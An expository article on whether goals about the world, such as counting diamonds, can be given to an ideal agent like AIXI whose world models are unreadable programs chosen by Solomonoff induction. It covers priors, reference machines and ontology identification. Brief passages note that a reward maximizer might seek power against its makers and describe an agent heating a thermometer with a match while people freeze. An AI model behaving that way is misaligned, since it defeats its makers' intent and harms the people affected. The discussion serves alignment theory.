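# Whether goals can be specified over the world models produced by universal induction

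## What would it mean to give a universal predictor a goal?

Universal induction, or Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It predicts what comes next in a sequence of data by considering every computer program that could have produced the data so far and averaging their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. No real computer can fully carry out the method, but theorists study it as an ideal of learning from experience. Marcus Hutter later added a rule for choosing actions, which produced AIXI, an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward it receives through its input. Since at least 2011, researchers have asked whether such an agent could instead pursue a goal about the world, such as making as many diamonds as possible. Specifying such a goal is difficult because everything the agent has learned about the world is contained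 in programs that nobody designed and perhaps nobody can read.

### Programs, priors and posterior weights

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. Alan Turing made the idea exact in 1936 with an imaginary device, the Turing machine. It has an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules for the head's next move. According to the Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can compute anything that a person could work out by a fixed procedure. Some are universal, which means they can imitate any other Turing machine when given a coded description of it. Universal induction picks one universal computer as its reference machine, so that the length of a program is a definite number of bits.

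Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that infinitely many programs perform any computable task, even one as small as printing "hello world". This matters to anyone who wants to look inside the programs, because two of them can print the same output and have nothing else in common.

Each program counts as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Before any data arrive, each hypothesis has a prior weight; under the universal prior a program of n bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ. Data then change the weights through Bayes' rule:

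posterior weight of H = (prior weight of H × probability H gave to the data) ÷ (the sum of that same product over all hypotheses)

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about a coin: that it is fair, with prior weight 0.9, and that it has heads on both sides, with prior weight 0.1. The coin lands heads five times. The probability of this is 1/32 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is two-headed. Multiplying the prior weights by these probabilities gives about 0.028 and 0.1, so the two-headed hypothesis now has a posterior weight of about 0.78. The predictor averages the two hypotheses' predictions using their new weights, which gives a probability of about 0.89 that the next toss is heads.

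The predictor never settles on a single hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter stress that good prediction does not require selecting one. If the true source of the data is among the hypotheses and has any nonzero prior weight, the mixture's expected total error stays below a finite bound, and its predictions converge on the correct ones.

### From predicting to acting

A predictor has no preferences, so an agent also needs a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Because outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares actions by expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. For example, an agent whose utility is proportional to money would choose a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $10, because the gamble's expected value is $50.

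The same arithmetic can favour acting on something unlikely. In another of Rathmanner and Hutter's examples, a patient has a 10% chance of cancer. The loss is 1 for missing a cancer and 0.01 for treating a healthy patient. The expected loss is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 with treatment and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 without it, so the right decision is to treat the patient, who is probably well. Similarly, when an agent has infinitely many hypotheses, one with little weight can still determine what the agent does if enough is at stake under it.

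*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the standard description of how such an agent interacts with its environment. At each step the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and, in some versions, a numerical reward. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A hypothesis about the environment is a program that takes in the agent's actions and gives probabilities for the percepts that follow. The description contains no places, objects or matter, and the agent learns about the world only through its percepts.

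AIXI combines universal induction with planning. It weights every computable environment by the length of its program, revises the weights after each percept, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, taking its own later choices into account. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent collects more expected reward on average across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, although another agent may do better in a particular environment. AIXI is incomputable, and the known ways of approximating it are impractical. It is still a useful test case because it already has all the computing power it could use, so if someone cannot give it a goal, a faster machine would not help.

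Reward is a narrow kind of goal because something has to send it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a more general agent, whose utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every history, and treats AIXI as the special case in which that number comes from the rewards. Wyeth and Hutter generalize AIXI in the same direction, partly because a reward maximizer would arguably seek power at its makers' expense, whatever rewards they chose. In both works, the utility function still takes a history as its input, so it can assign high utility to any pattern of actions and percepts but has no direct access to objects in the world, such as diamonds.

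### World models and what they contain

A program takes in actions and outputs percepts, passing through internal states along the way. These states, with the rules for moving from one to the next, are its world model. (Genewein and colleagues use the phrase for AIXI's whole weighted mixture, but the narrower sense is better here because the question about diamonds arises for each program separately.) The ontology of a world model is the kinds of things that exist in it and the kinds of states they can be in.

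Heat is a convenient example because people have changed their minds about it. *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat* (Votsis and Schurz, 2012) describes Antoine Lavoisier's eighteenth-century theory that heat is a substance, which he named caloric. In this theory, caloric was an elastic fluid, almost impossible to perceive, that flowed from warmer bodies to colder ones. Its particles repelled one another, ordinary matter attracted them, and the total amount never changed. As a world model, the theory has an ontology of bodies and caloric, a state that gives the amount of caloric in each body, and rules that determine how the fluid flows. A hot spoon in a cup of cold water loses caloric and the water gains it, so the model correctly predicts that the spoon will cool and the water will warm up. People can read the temperatures on a thermometer, but the amount of caloric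 is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity in the model that helps explain what people observe.

Later physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules. The prediction about the spoon hardly changed, but the explanation no longer included the fluid. This is an ontology shift, a change in the ontology of the model the agent relies on most.

Suppose an agent's maker gives it the goal of keeping plenty of caloric in a room, because people in the room like to be warm. After the shift, no state of the agent's favoured model contains any caloric. If the agent takes the goal literally, every possible future scores zero and it has no reason to light the stove. *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the reply most people would give. Heat has turned out to be disordered kinetic energy, which warm water still has, so the water still has heat, and the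 agent should carry its goal over to the new description.

That translation seems right for the stove, but it can change what an agent does. In Lavoisier's theory the world's total caloric could not be increased, whereas in the newer theory anyone can increase the total heat by rubbing two sticks together. An agent with the goal of increasing the world's caloric had nothing to do before the shift and has plenty to do after it, and it is not obvious that its maker wanted this. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers a later change in the theory of heat. Its example is an agent that must hold a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers have specified through the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. Its goal is then no longer well defined, which de Blanc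 calls an "ontological crisis".

In universal induction, every computable hypothesis has some weight from the beginning, and an ontology shift happens when data move weight from one hypothesis to another. The superseded hypothesis keeps a little weight unless it gave probability zero to something that happened. So the agent has to evaluate its goal under the fluid theory, the molecular theory, and every other surviving hypothesis at the same time.

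### Where the difficulty lies

Rathmanner and Hutter write that a complete hypothesis amounts to a probability distribution over observations and needs no meaningful mechanism behind it. From a practical point of view, they say, only the predictions matter, not the models themselves. This indifference to mechanism is a large part of what makes universal induction so general, but it is awkward for anyone with a goal, because most goals concern what lies behind the observations.

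Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses diamonds as a simple example of this difficulty. The amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. But if the agent sees the world through a webcam, only the outputs of its programs have a known meaning, as predictions of the bits the camera sends. A successful program's working tape may hold an atom-by-atom model of the room, but there is no general rule for finding that model or reading its format.

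To score an action, the agent calculates the action's expected utility under each program, multiplies it by the program's posterior weight, and adds up the results. The agent can use the same utility function for every program if utility depends on actions and percepts, because all the programs produce output in the same format. If utility depends on diamonds, the agent also needs an interpretation map for each program, which is a rule that specifies which parts of the program's internal state count as diamond.

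Percepts alone cannot show whether such a map is correct. If two programs always make the same predictions, Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor at every step, so the ratio of their weights never changes from its prior value. If, under the map, one program contains a tonne of diamond and the other contains none, no future observation will favour one program over the other.

The easy solution is to define the goal over percepts. De Blanc notes that the set of possible percept sequences is one part of an agent's ontology that never changes, so a goal defined over it always stays well defined. He still finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and any signal at its inputs is only a proxy for those effects.

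### Three questions

This is usually called the ontology identification problem. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, defines it as the problem of connecting ontologies to a system's goals so that changing the ontology doesn't change the goal's effect, and argues that the term covers many problems of unequal difficulty. The definition assumes that the goal had the right effect before the change. It helps to separate three questions.

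Specifying a goal over programs that nobody has seen requires a rule that takes any program in any state and returns a number. De Blanc observes that a programmer who assigns utilities to states by hand must be able to understand the ontology, which is likely if the programmer designed it and much less likely if an agent learned it from experience. It is easy to write a rule that applies to every program, but the rule can be worthless as a goal, as "count the ones on the working tape" is.

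Arbital distinguishes two obstacles to making the rule refer to what its author meant. The author may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since quarks may be made of something physics has yet to find. Or the author may know what a diamond is but be unable to find one in the agent's model. LessWrong's tutorial *ontology identification* describes the first as binding a goal to an unknown territory and the second as binding it to an unknown map. Better physics would remove only the first obstacle.

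The rule must keep referring to the same thing as the evidence changes. The tutorial describes a programmer who shows the agent graphite, buckytubes and a diamond through its webcam, and watches which parts of the model become active. The programmer might find carbon this way, but if the agent then revised its internal representation to make it more efficient, the programmer would have to find carbon again, even though nobody had discovered anything new about it. In AIXI the same thing would happen whenever a differently built program came to outweigh the one the programmer had studied.

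Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose an agent's goal is for its thermometer to send high readings. Every program predicts those readings, so the goal has a value under all of them and will mean the same thing after any revolution in physics. But the goal is only about the thermometer, so the agent can satisfy it by holding a match to the bulb while the people in the room freeze. If a programmer instead defines the goal by correctly locating the caloric in today's best program, the goal refers to what she meant, but it may refer to nothing if a program without caloric becomes the best one.

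## How does the universal prior weight computable hypotheses?

An agent that scores its actions under every program consistent with its observations needs a weight for each program. The universal prior assigns weights by length, halving a program's weight for each additional bit. Theorists write the prior either as the probability that random coin tosses produce such a program or as a weighted average of probability models. Both versions predict very well in the long run, and both depend on the choice of reference machine.

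### Programs written by coin tosses

The usual reference machine has three tapes. It reads its program from an input tape, does its working on another, and prints its output on the last. It reads and prints in one direction only, so it can never take back a bit it has printed. Now imagine that someone writes the program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. The tosses will spell out any particular program of n bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Solomonoff's formula gives a string of data x the probability that the machine, running on such tosses, prints something that begins with x:

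M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal if removing bits from its end would prevent it from printing x. Without this condition, the sum would count the same program many times, because a 10-bit program still prints x when any of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings is added to its end. The agent predicts the next bit by calculating the probability of a 1 after x as M(x1) ÷ M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

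M(x) can never exceed one because the minimal programs for x are prefix-free, meaning that none is the beginning of another. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, illustrate prefix-free codes with a box that holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. If the code for a carrot is 0, for an apple 10 and for an orange 11, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to one. Adding the code 1 for "some fruit" would raise the total to 1.5, because coin tosses that begin with 10 would count as both "some fruit" and "apple". An endless run of tosses can begin with at most one code from a prefix-free set, so the codes' shares of the possible runs cannot add up to more than one, a result known as Kraft's inequality.

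Rathmanner and Hutter derive the preference for short programs from a principle of indifference. They fix a large length and treat all bit strings of that length as equally likely. A program that needs only the first n bits can be followed by any ending, so it accounts for a 2⁻ⁿ share of the strings. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) doubts that simplicity or indifference explains why the method works. The same family of priors results if a biased coin generates the bits, although a program's weight then no longer depends on its length alone.

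### Shortest descriptions

The other way of writing the prior uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x. A string of a thousand 9s has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a string of a thousand random digits has high complexity because the program has to contain the digits.

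Probability models have a complexity too, namely the length of the shortest program that computes the model's probabilities. Solomonoff's method can then be written as a mixture:

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x) over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν

Here ν(x) is the probability that the model ν gives to data beginning with x. "Lower semicomputable" means that some algorithm can produce rising estimates that converge to the right value, although there may be no way to tell how close the latest estimate is. A semimeasure is like a probability distribution except that its probabilities may add up to less than 1.

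The mixture is closely related to the coin-toss formula. A universal machine can imitate any other machine T after reading a prefix q that describes T. Random tosses begin with q with probability 2^(−length of q), and the later tosses serve as random input to T. So the programs in Solomonoff's sum fall into groups, one for each prefix, and each group contributes the probability of its prefix multiplied by the probabilities that T produces from random input. Deterministic programs can therefore add up to a hypothesis that involves chance. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of someone who knows that a cat is behind one door and a dog is behind the other, and is 60% confident that the cat is behind the first. Each arrangement is fully determined, and the 0.6 probability of a cat behind the first door comes from weighting the two arrangements.

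*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) cites a proof by Wood and colleagues that the two constructions, M and ξ, produce the same class of priors. Rathmanner and Hutter treat M and ξ as equal up to a constant factor for a given reference machine. The hypotheses are deterministic programs in M and probability models in ξ, which matters to anyone who wants to extract an ontology from them.

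### Why some probability goes missing

M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), whereas under an ordinary probability distribution they would add up to exactly M(x), because a 0 or a 1 must come next. The sum falls short because some programs print x and then nothing more, for example because they enter an endless loop. Wyeth and Hutter give a simple semimeasure of this kind, which describes a process that ends before the first bit with probability 1/2 and otherwise tosses a fair coin forever. A first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 each have probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/2 is the probability that no bit appears.

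Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability distributions, so there is no general way to exclude the hypotheses that don't. Sterkenburg traces this difficulty to a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing at each step a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of 0.5 or less. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, and a mixture of all computable probability distributions cannot itself be computable. The wider class of lower semicomputable semimeasures does contain mixtures of all its own members, and M is one such mixture. Sterkenburg thinks theorists accept semimeasures mainly because they need this formal property.

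Solomonoff also proposed rescaling the predictions at each step so that they sum to 1. If M assigns probability 0.5 to a 0 and 0.4 to a 1, the rescaled probabilities are 5/9 and 4/9. According to Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the rescaled prior is no longer even lower semicomputable. The alternative is to leave the probabilities unscaled and interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the data will end here. This choice matters once an agent has to assign utilities to histories that stop.

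### Three programs and one observation

Three hypotheses whose shortest programs are 10, 12 and 20 bits long have weights of 2⁻¹⁰, 2⁻¹² and 2⁻²⁰, a ratio of 1024 : 256 : 1. If there were no others, they would start with about 79.9%, 20.0% and 0.08% of the total weight.

An observation then refutes the 10-bit hypothesis, whose weight falls to zero. The other two hypotheses had predicted that observation with certainty, so the ratio of their weights stays at 256 : 1. Both are now more probable, with the 12-bit hypothesis holding 99.6% of the remaining weight and the 20-bit hypothesis 0.4%. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the general rule for deterministic programs: the posterior weight of a program that fits the data is 2^(−length), divided by the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that fit.

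The 20-bit hypothesis can catch up only by predicting better. Suppose that from now on the 12-bit hypothesis gives each bit a probability of 1/2, while the 20-bit hypothesis gives probability 1 to every bit that arrives. Each new bit halves the 12-bit hypothesis's lead. After eight bits the two are level, and after eighteen the 20-bit hypothesis is ahead by 1024 to 1. Each bit that the longer hypothesis correctly predicts with certainty, and the shorter one treats as a coin toss, therefore offsets one extra bit of length.

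The arithmetic is simpler with only three programs than in the full prior. Neth notes that a string's probability in the full prior depends on how many programs produce it as well as on how short they are. The weight of a theory such as the molecular theory of heat is likewise the combined weight of many programs.

### How the weights limit prediction errors

The main results about universal induction rest on a property called dominance. If μ is any hypothesis in the mixture, then for every string x:

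ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

The inequality holds because its right-hand side is one of the nonnegative terms that add up to ξ(x). However long the data become, the mixture gives them at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives them.

Now let μ be the true source of the data, and assume that it is a computable probability distribution. At each step, take the difference between the mixture's probability and μ's probability for each possible next bit, and square it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected total of these squares, over an infinite number of steps, is less than

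K(μ) × ln 2 + a constant

where ln 2 is about 0.69. For a source with a complexity of 20 bits, this comes to about 13.9 plus the constant. An infinite series of squares can have a finite sum only if the squares shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the correct ones.

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the steps of the proof. By dominance, the ratio μ(x) ÷ ξ(x) is at most 2^K(μ), so its natural logarithm is at most K(μ) × ln 2. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term for each bit. The expected value of each term is the relative entropy between the two predictions at that step, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. These relative entropies add up to at most K(μ) × ln 2, and each is at least as large as the sum of the squared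 differences between the predictions at that step, so the squared differences also add up to at most K(μ) × ln 2. The extra constant comes from replacing ξ with M.

Sterkenburg gives a bound that needs no assumption about where the data come from. A predictor's loss, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On any data, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a given hypothesis by at most the hypothesis's complexity, so its loss is never more than 20 bits above that of a 20-bit hypothesis. If the data follow a computable sequence with no randomness, the mixture makes only finitely many errors, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

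These results limit the total error but do not determine when the errors occur. Rathmanner and Hutter consider an unbroken run of 1s. After n 1s, M gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), which is higher when n is simpler. A 0 is therefore more probable after a million 1s than after 982,093, because "print a million 1s and then a 0" is a shorter program. Both probabilities are tiny, but hypotheses under which the world changes at some easily described moment always keep some weight.

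Rathmanner and Hutter also report a bound that depends on what the agent has already seen. Their example is a camera that repeatedly sends the same image, which has a complexity of about a million bits. Before the first image arrives, the bound on total error is correspondingly large. Once the agent has seen the image, a short program can copy it, so the bound on all future error becomes small.

None of this restricts what the programs contain. The proof uses only the probabilities of strings and the lengths of programs, so it applies whether a program simulates atoms, simulates caloric, or contains nothing anyone could recognize. An agent can therefore be guaranteed to predict its percepts well without any assurance that one of its programs contains something its maker would call a diamond.

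### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, but the invariance theorem limits how much this matters. If a c-bit interpreter lets one universal machine run programs written for another, then any program for the second machine also runs on the first when the interpreter is put in front of it. If each machine has a c-bit interpreter for the other, the complexity of any string or hypothesis differs between them by at most c bits, and its weight by a factor of at most 2^c.

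That factor can be as large as about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit interpreter. The ratio between two hypotheses' weights can change by even more, because a new machine may lengthen one program by c bits and shorten the other by c. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) accordingly gives a limit of 4^c for the change in a weight after the weights are rescaled to sum to one. In the three-program example, four bits would be enough to remove the 12-bit hypothesis's lead over the 20-bit one, since both programs could become 16 bits long, changing the ratio from 256 : 1 to 1 : 1.

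Sterkenburg notes that, under the invariance theorem, the difference between the complexities that any two fixed machines assign shrinks towards zero per bit as the data grows. But for any fixed data, one can choose machines that make the difference as large as one likes. Young adds that a sufficiently poor choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large.

Critics conclude that the prior is subjective. Neth asks what the agent should predict after ten 0s. In an ordinary programming language, "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten 0s and then 1s", so another 0 seems likely. But the second program is shorter on some universal machines, and an agent that uses one of them may expect a 1. The theory alone gives no reason to prefer the ordinary language to these machines.

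One reply is to require a natural machine. Rathmanner and Hutter call a machine natural if it does not make intuitively complicated strings look simple, and they assume that any two natural machines can run each other's programs with a short interpreter. They concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural", and that judging other machines against the most natural one would be circular.

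Averaging over all universal machines does not remove the choice either. Young proves that such an average belongs to the same class of priors, and somebody still has to decide how much weight each machine gets.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) contains a more modest reply, that the theory's predictions are only those that hold for every universal machine. For instance, after a long enough run of 1s, another 1 is almost certain under every machine. This is enough for theorems about the long run, but an agent that maximizes expected utility has to act on a finite history and needs specific probabilities to compare its options. Changing a weight by a factor of 256 can easily change which action scores highest.

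Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept that simplicity depends on the language and argue that every learner needs some bias of this kind. They take an unknown function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and reveal that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, and equally many of them give each possible value at 0, so a learner that weighted them all equally would have learned nothing about the function's value at 0.

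One proposal is to measure length from an "information vantage point", which includes everything the predictor already has access to. For someone who has memorized *Hamlet*, the words "Text of Hamlet" completely describe the play, while someone without a copy needs the whole text. From that vantage point, a rival can outpredict universal induction only to the extent that its own code already contains information about the data. This is a good justification for letting the machine reflect what the predictor knows, but the weights still depend on the machine, so two predictors with different background knowledge will start with different weights.

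The most common reply is that the choice of universal prior stops mattering as data accumulate. Every universal prior dominates every other, so they all agree about which events have probability zero. A theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that their predictions almost surely converge. Neth grants this for the sake of argument but notes that convergence doesn't help in the short run. Sterkenburg adds that for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

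The reference machine sets the ratio of prior weights between two programs, and data never change this ratio if the programs always make the same predictions. If an agent has a goal about the world and its utility function values the two programs differently, the choice of machine can permanently affect its decisions.

### Why nobody can run it

Finding K(x) requires knowing which short programs print x. Some short programs will still be running after any given time, and no general method can tell whether they will eventually print x. A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer and adding to the total whenever one prints x. But a prediction is the ratio of two such totals, and since both keep rising, the ratio can move up or down. Sterkenburg calls the predictions merely limit-computable, which means that the estimates eventually approach the right answer,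 but the next estimate may be worse than the last.

Defenders reply that universal induction is an ideal, which real predictors can approximate by setting a time limit. Neth argues that defenders cannot combine this reply with the one about convergence. Putnam's argument shows that any computable approximation that is a proper probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case the convergence theorem does not apply to them. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed that if one approximation gives positive probability to an event that the other rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

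Neth considers the response that the agent's real beliefs are uncomputable and that it uses approximations only to calculate and report them. He objects that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear in what sense it could hold uncomputable beliefs.

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that universal induction is not a practical algorithm, but defend it as the best possible inference in the limit of infinite computing power. They also see preliminary evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate it. Sterkenburg thinks that calling a system an approximation of universal induction has little content, because for any computable prediction method, someone could choose a universal machine and a time limit that would make it count as one. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore excludes almost nothing. He concludes that designers should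 instead examine the assumptions built into their particular method. Any predictor that could actually run would fail to learn some computable worlds, and which ones would depend on its designer's choices.

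## Do the surviving hypotheses share a fixed ontology?

The hypotheses that survive an agent's observations share a fixed form but not a fixed ontology. However much the agent learns, they are all programs for the same reference machine and output percepts in the same alphabet. The internal states that produce those percepts can differ completely from one program to the next. Physicists have a method for deriving a single canonical model from the percepts alone, but that model may leave out the objects a goal is about.

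### What updating leaves alone

Bayes' rule multiplies the programs' weights, but it never adds a program to the list, changes a program's code or introduces a new kind of percept. In this respect universal induction is more stable than human science, where somebody had to think of the molecular theory of heat before anyone could test it.

In a sense, the programs share an ontology of tape symbols and rules for changing them. A goal can refer to those symbols unambiguously, but the same symbols can represent different things in different programs. The same code for multiplying two stored numbers might calculate force from mass and acceleration in one program and electrical power from current and voltage in another. Human programmers use variable names to keep track of what the numbers represent, but the names don't affect what the machine computes.

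### Three programs for a blinking light

Suppose a sensor sends one bit per second, and the bits so far are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Three programs fit the data, with lengths invented for the example:

| Program | Length | What happens inside it | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 bits | A simulated lamp blinks in front of the sensor | 0.4% |
| B | 12 bits | A single stored bit flips every second | 99.6% |
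| C | 24 bits | A simulated screen flashes in front of a lamp that is off | 0.02% |

The shares follow from the program lengths, which give weights of 2⁻²⁰, 2⁻¹² and 2⁻²⁴, in the ratio 16 : 4096 : 1. Further readings of the same pattern do not change the shares, because all three programs predict the pattern with certainty. A reading that broke it would refute all three. On a reference machine with a built-in command for simulating lamps, A might be the shortest program, and further readings would not change its lead.

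Suppose the agent's maker wants the lamp to be lit. Under A the lamp is lit every other second, and under C it is never lit. B has no lamp, unless the maker decides that its stored bit stands for one. If she does, the agent assigns a probability of about 99.98% to the lamp being lit when the sensor next reads 1. If she counts only A's lamp, the probability is 0.4%. The sensor readings are the same either way, so she can't use them to decide which interpretation map to use.

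A and C contradict each other about the lamp, but B makes no claim about lamps and is compatible with both. B's 99.6% share is therefore not the probability that there is no lamp. Posterior weights behave like probabilities for the next percept, but not necessarily for statements about the world, since a program may not settle whether a given statement is true.

### Why better predictions don't settle the contents

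An agent's predictions can converge without its world models converging. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) describes the convergence of the predictions as Solomonoff's central result, but the theorem does not restrict what the programs contain. Even an infinite run of data would not eliminate any program that prints the right sequence.

A one-bit sensor may be too poor a test. An agent with a camera and a pair of hands could walk round the lamp, touch the bulb and pull out the plug. B would fail at once, and any short program that predicted all of those percepts would probably have to contain something very like a lamp. Rich percepts rule out trivial programs, and they may well push most of the weight onto programs that a physicist would find reasonable.

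They cannot rule out the relatives of program C, however. For any program that fits the data, there is a longer one that simulates a computer running it in an otherwise empty universe. If the simulation adds 30 bits, the longer program always has about a billionth of the original's weight. Arbital gives a more elaborate example, in which a program simulates a large universe, finds a superintelligent civilization that has evolved there, and induces it to predict the agent's percepts. To look for diamonds in this program, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the superintelligence and interpret its thoughts. Even then, it would work only if one of those thoughts was an estimate of the diamonds in the agent's own surroundings.

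The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that theories can conflict with each other and still fit all possible observations. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by data, and they still dispute whether science offers any genuine examples. Among programs, examples are easy to construct, as A and C show. Scientists who face such a tie usually prefer the simpler theory, and the universal prior also favors simpler programs. But the simplest program here is B, which has no lamp in it, so favoring it doesn't give the maker what she needs. The agent also never discards A and C.

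### One predictor, several lists of hypotheses

Besides the doubt about what the listed hypotheses contain, the list itself is partly a matter of choice, because different lists can average to the same predictor.

For example, a fair coin can be described by a single hypothesis, under which every toss has a 1/2 probability of heads. It can also be described by two equally weighted hypotheses. Under one, the first toss is certain to be heads, and under the other, it is certain to be tails. Every later toss is fair under both. The two descriptions agree on the probability of every sequence of tosses, but the first toss rules out a hypothesis only in the second description.

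Similarly, for universal induction, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that Solomonoff's coin-toss prior and Leonid Levin's mixture of probability models define exactly the same set of priors. One half of the proof uses the familiar grouping of programs by prefix. The other half starts from any mixture and builds a matching universal machine. It writes each hypothesis's weight as a sum of powers of two and gives the hypothesis one code for each term. For example, a hypothesis with weight 3/8 gets a two-bit code and a three-bit code, since 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8. The new machine reads a code and then runs the corresponding hypothesis on the coin tosses that follow.

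The choice of construction changes what an agent finds when it looks for a lamp. In the coin-toss version, A, B and C are separate programs, and each adds to the total. In the mixture from the previous section, a hypothesis is a rule that assigns probabilities to strings, and its weight depends on the length of its shortest program. A, B and C all compute the same rule, so they count as one hypothesis with the weight of B. A and C drop out, which leaves no trace of a lamp.

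Even among mixtures, the weights are not unique. Wood and colleagues note that a universal mixture ξ belongs to the class of hypotheses that it averages. Suppose ξ has a weight of one in a million in its own mixture. Halving every weight and then adding one half to the weight of ξ gives ½ξ + ½ξ, which is ξ again. Data never change the weight of ξ in either version, because ξ always predicts exactly what the whole mixture predicts. Its weight therefore stays at one millionth in the first version and slightly more than half in the second, although both versions make the same predictions for every sequence of percepts.

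A predictor can have the usual guarantee of convergence without being a universal mixture, because convergence requires only dominance. Wood and colleagues show that every universal mixture loses a little probability at every step to programs that stop printing there. They take a dominant predictor and adjust it to assign probability exactly 1/2 to each value of the first bit, so it loses no probability at that step. The adjusted predictor still dominates every hypothesis, but no weighting of the full list produces it. Sterkenburg makes the related point that a predictor's dominance doesn't depend on how we represent it.

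This means that an agent's predictions do not determine its expected utility when its goal is about the world. Two agents could make the same predictions about every percept in every situation and still expect different numbers of diamonds, because their makers had divided the same predictor into different hypotheses. A maker therefore has to choose a particular list of programs before interpreting what is in them.

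### Do the percepts determine a canonical model?

Even if many models fit the same percepts, one may be privileged. Computational mechanics, an approach to finding structure in random processes that grew out of the physics of chaos, is said to identify it. According to *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), a complex system's architecture lies in its "causal states", and the model built from these states is the system's effective theory, the equivalent of its equations of motion.

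Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, define the causal states by sorting histories according to what they imply about the future. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future

The canonical model, called an ε-machine, consists of the causal states and the probabilities of moving between them. The blinking light has two causal states, one containing every history that ends in 1 and the other every history that ends in 0. Each reading moves the model from one state to the other.

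Three results make this model special. First, the causal states predict as well as the complete history, because every history in a state has the same forecast by definition, so nothing computed from the history could predict better. Second, any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well must subdivide the causal states, apart from histories with probability zero. A group that straddled two causal states would have to average their different forecasts, which increases uncertainty. In the example, a group that contained both histories ending in 1 and histories ending in 0 would give the next bit even odds, although the next bit is certain.

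The third result follows from the second. A model that subdivides the causal states needs more memory, so the causal states need less memory than any other grouping that predicts equally well. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure this memory in bits by the statistical complexity, −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s), summed over the causal states s. The blinking light spends half its time in each of two states, so its statistical complexity is one bit. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes the same quantity as the minimum information needed to reproduce the process.

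This answers the charge that every choice of model is arbitrary. The causal states depend only on the probabilities of the percepts, so two people with different reference machines would derive the same states from the same probabilities. The proofs assume, however, that those probabilities are known and that the process is stationary, meaning its statistics don't change over time. The difficulty for a maker with a goal is that the canonical model may leave out the things the goal is about. For the blinking light, the canonical model is program B. Anyone who starts from A or C and merges the states that forecast the same readings will also arrive at B, and the merging removes the lamp and the screen.

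Applying the method to the whole mixture instead of a single hypothesis would not help much. The mixture always gives some weight to hypotheses that the world will repeat its past, so its forecasts depend at least slightly on nearly every detail of the history. Almost no two histories would lead to exactly the same forecast, so the causal states would be little more than a list of histories.

### What the canonical model leaves out

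Shalizi and Crutchfield's processes only emit data, whereas an agent also acts. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) include actions in *AI in a vat* because they want efficient simulated worlds for testing AI systems. They define an agent's interface as the probabilities of its percepts given its actions. A world model, in their sense, is any process whose current state and the agent's current action determine the probabilities of the next percept, and whose past states do not depend on future actions.

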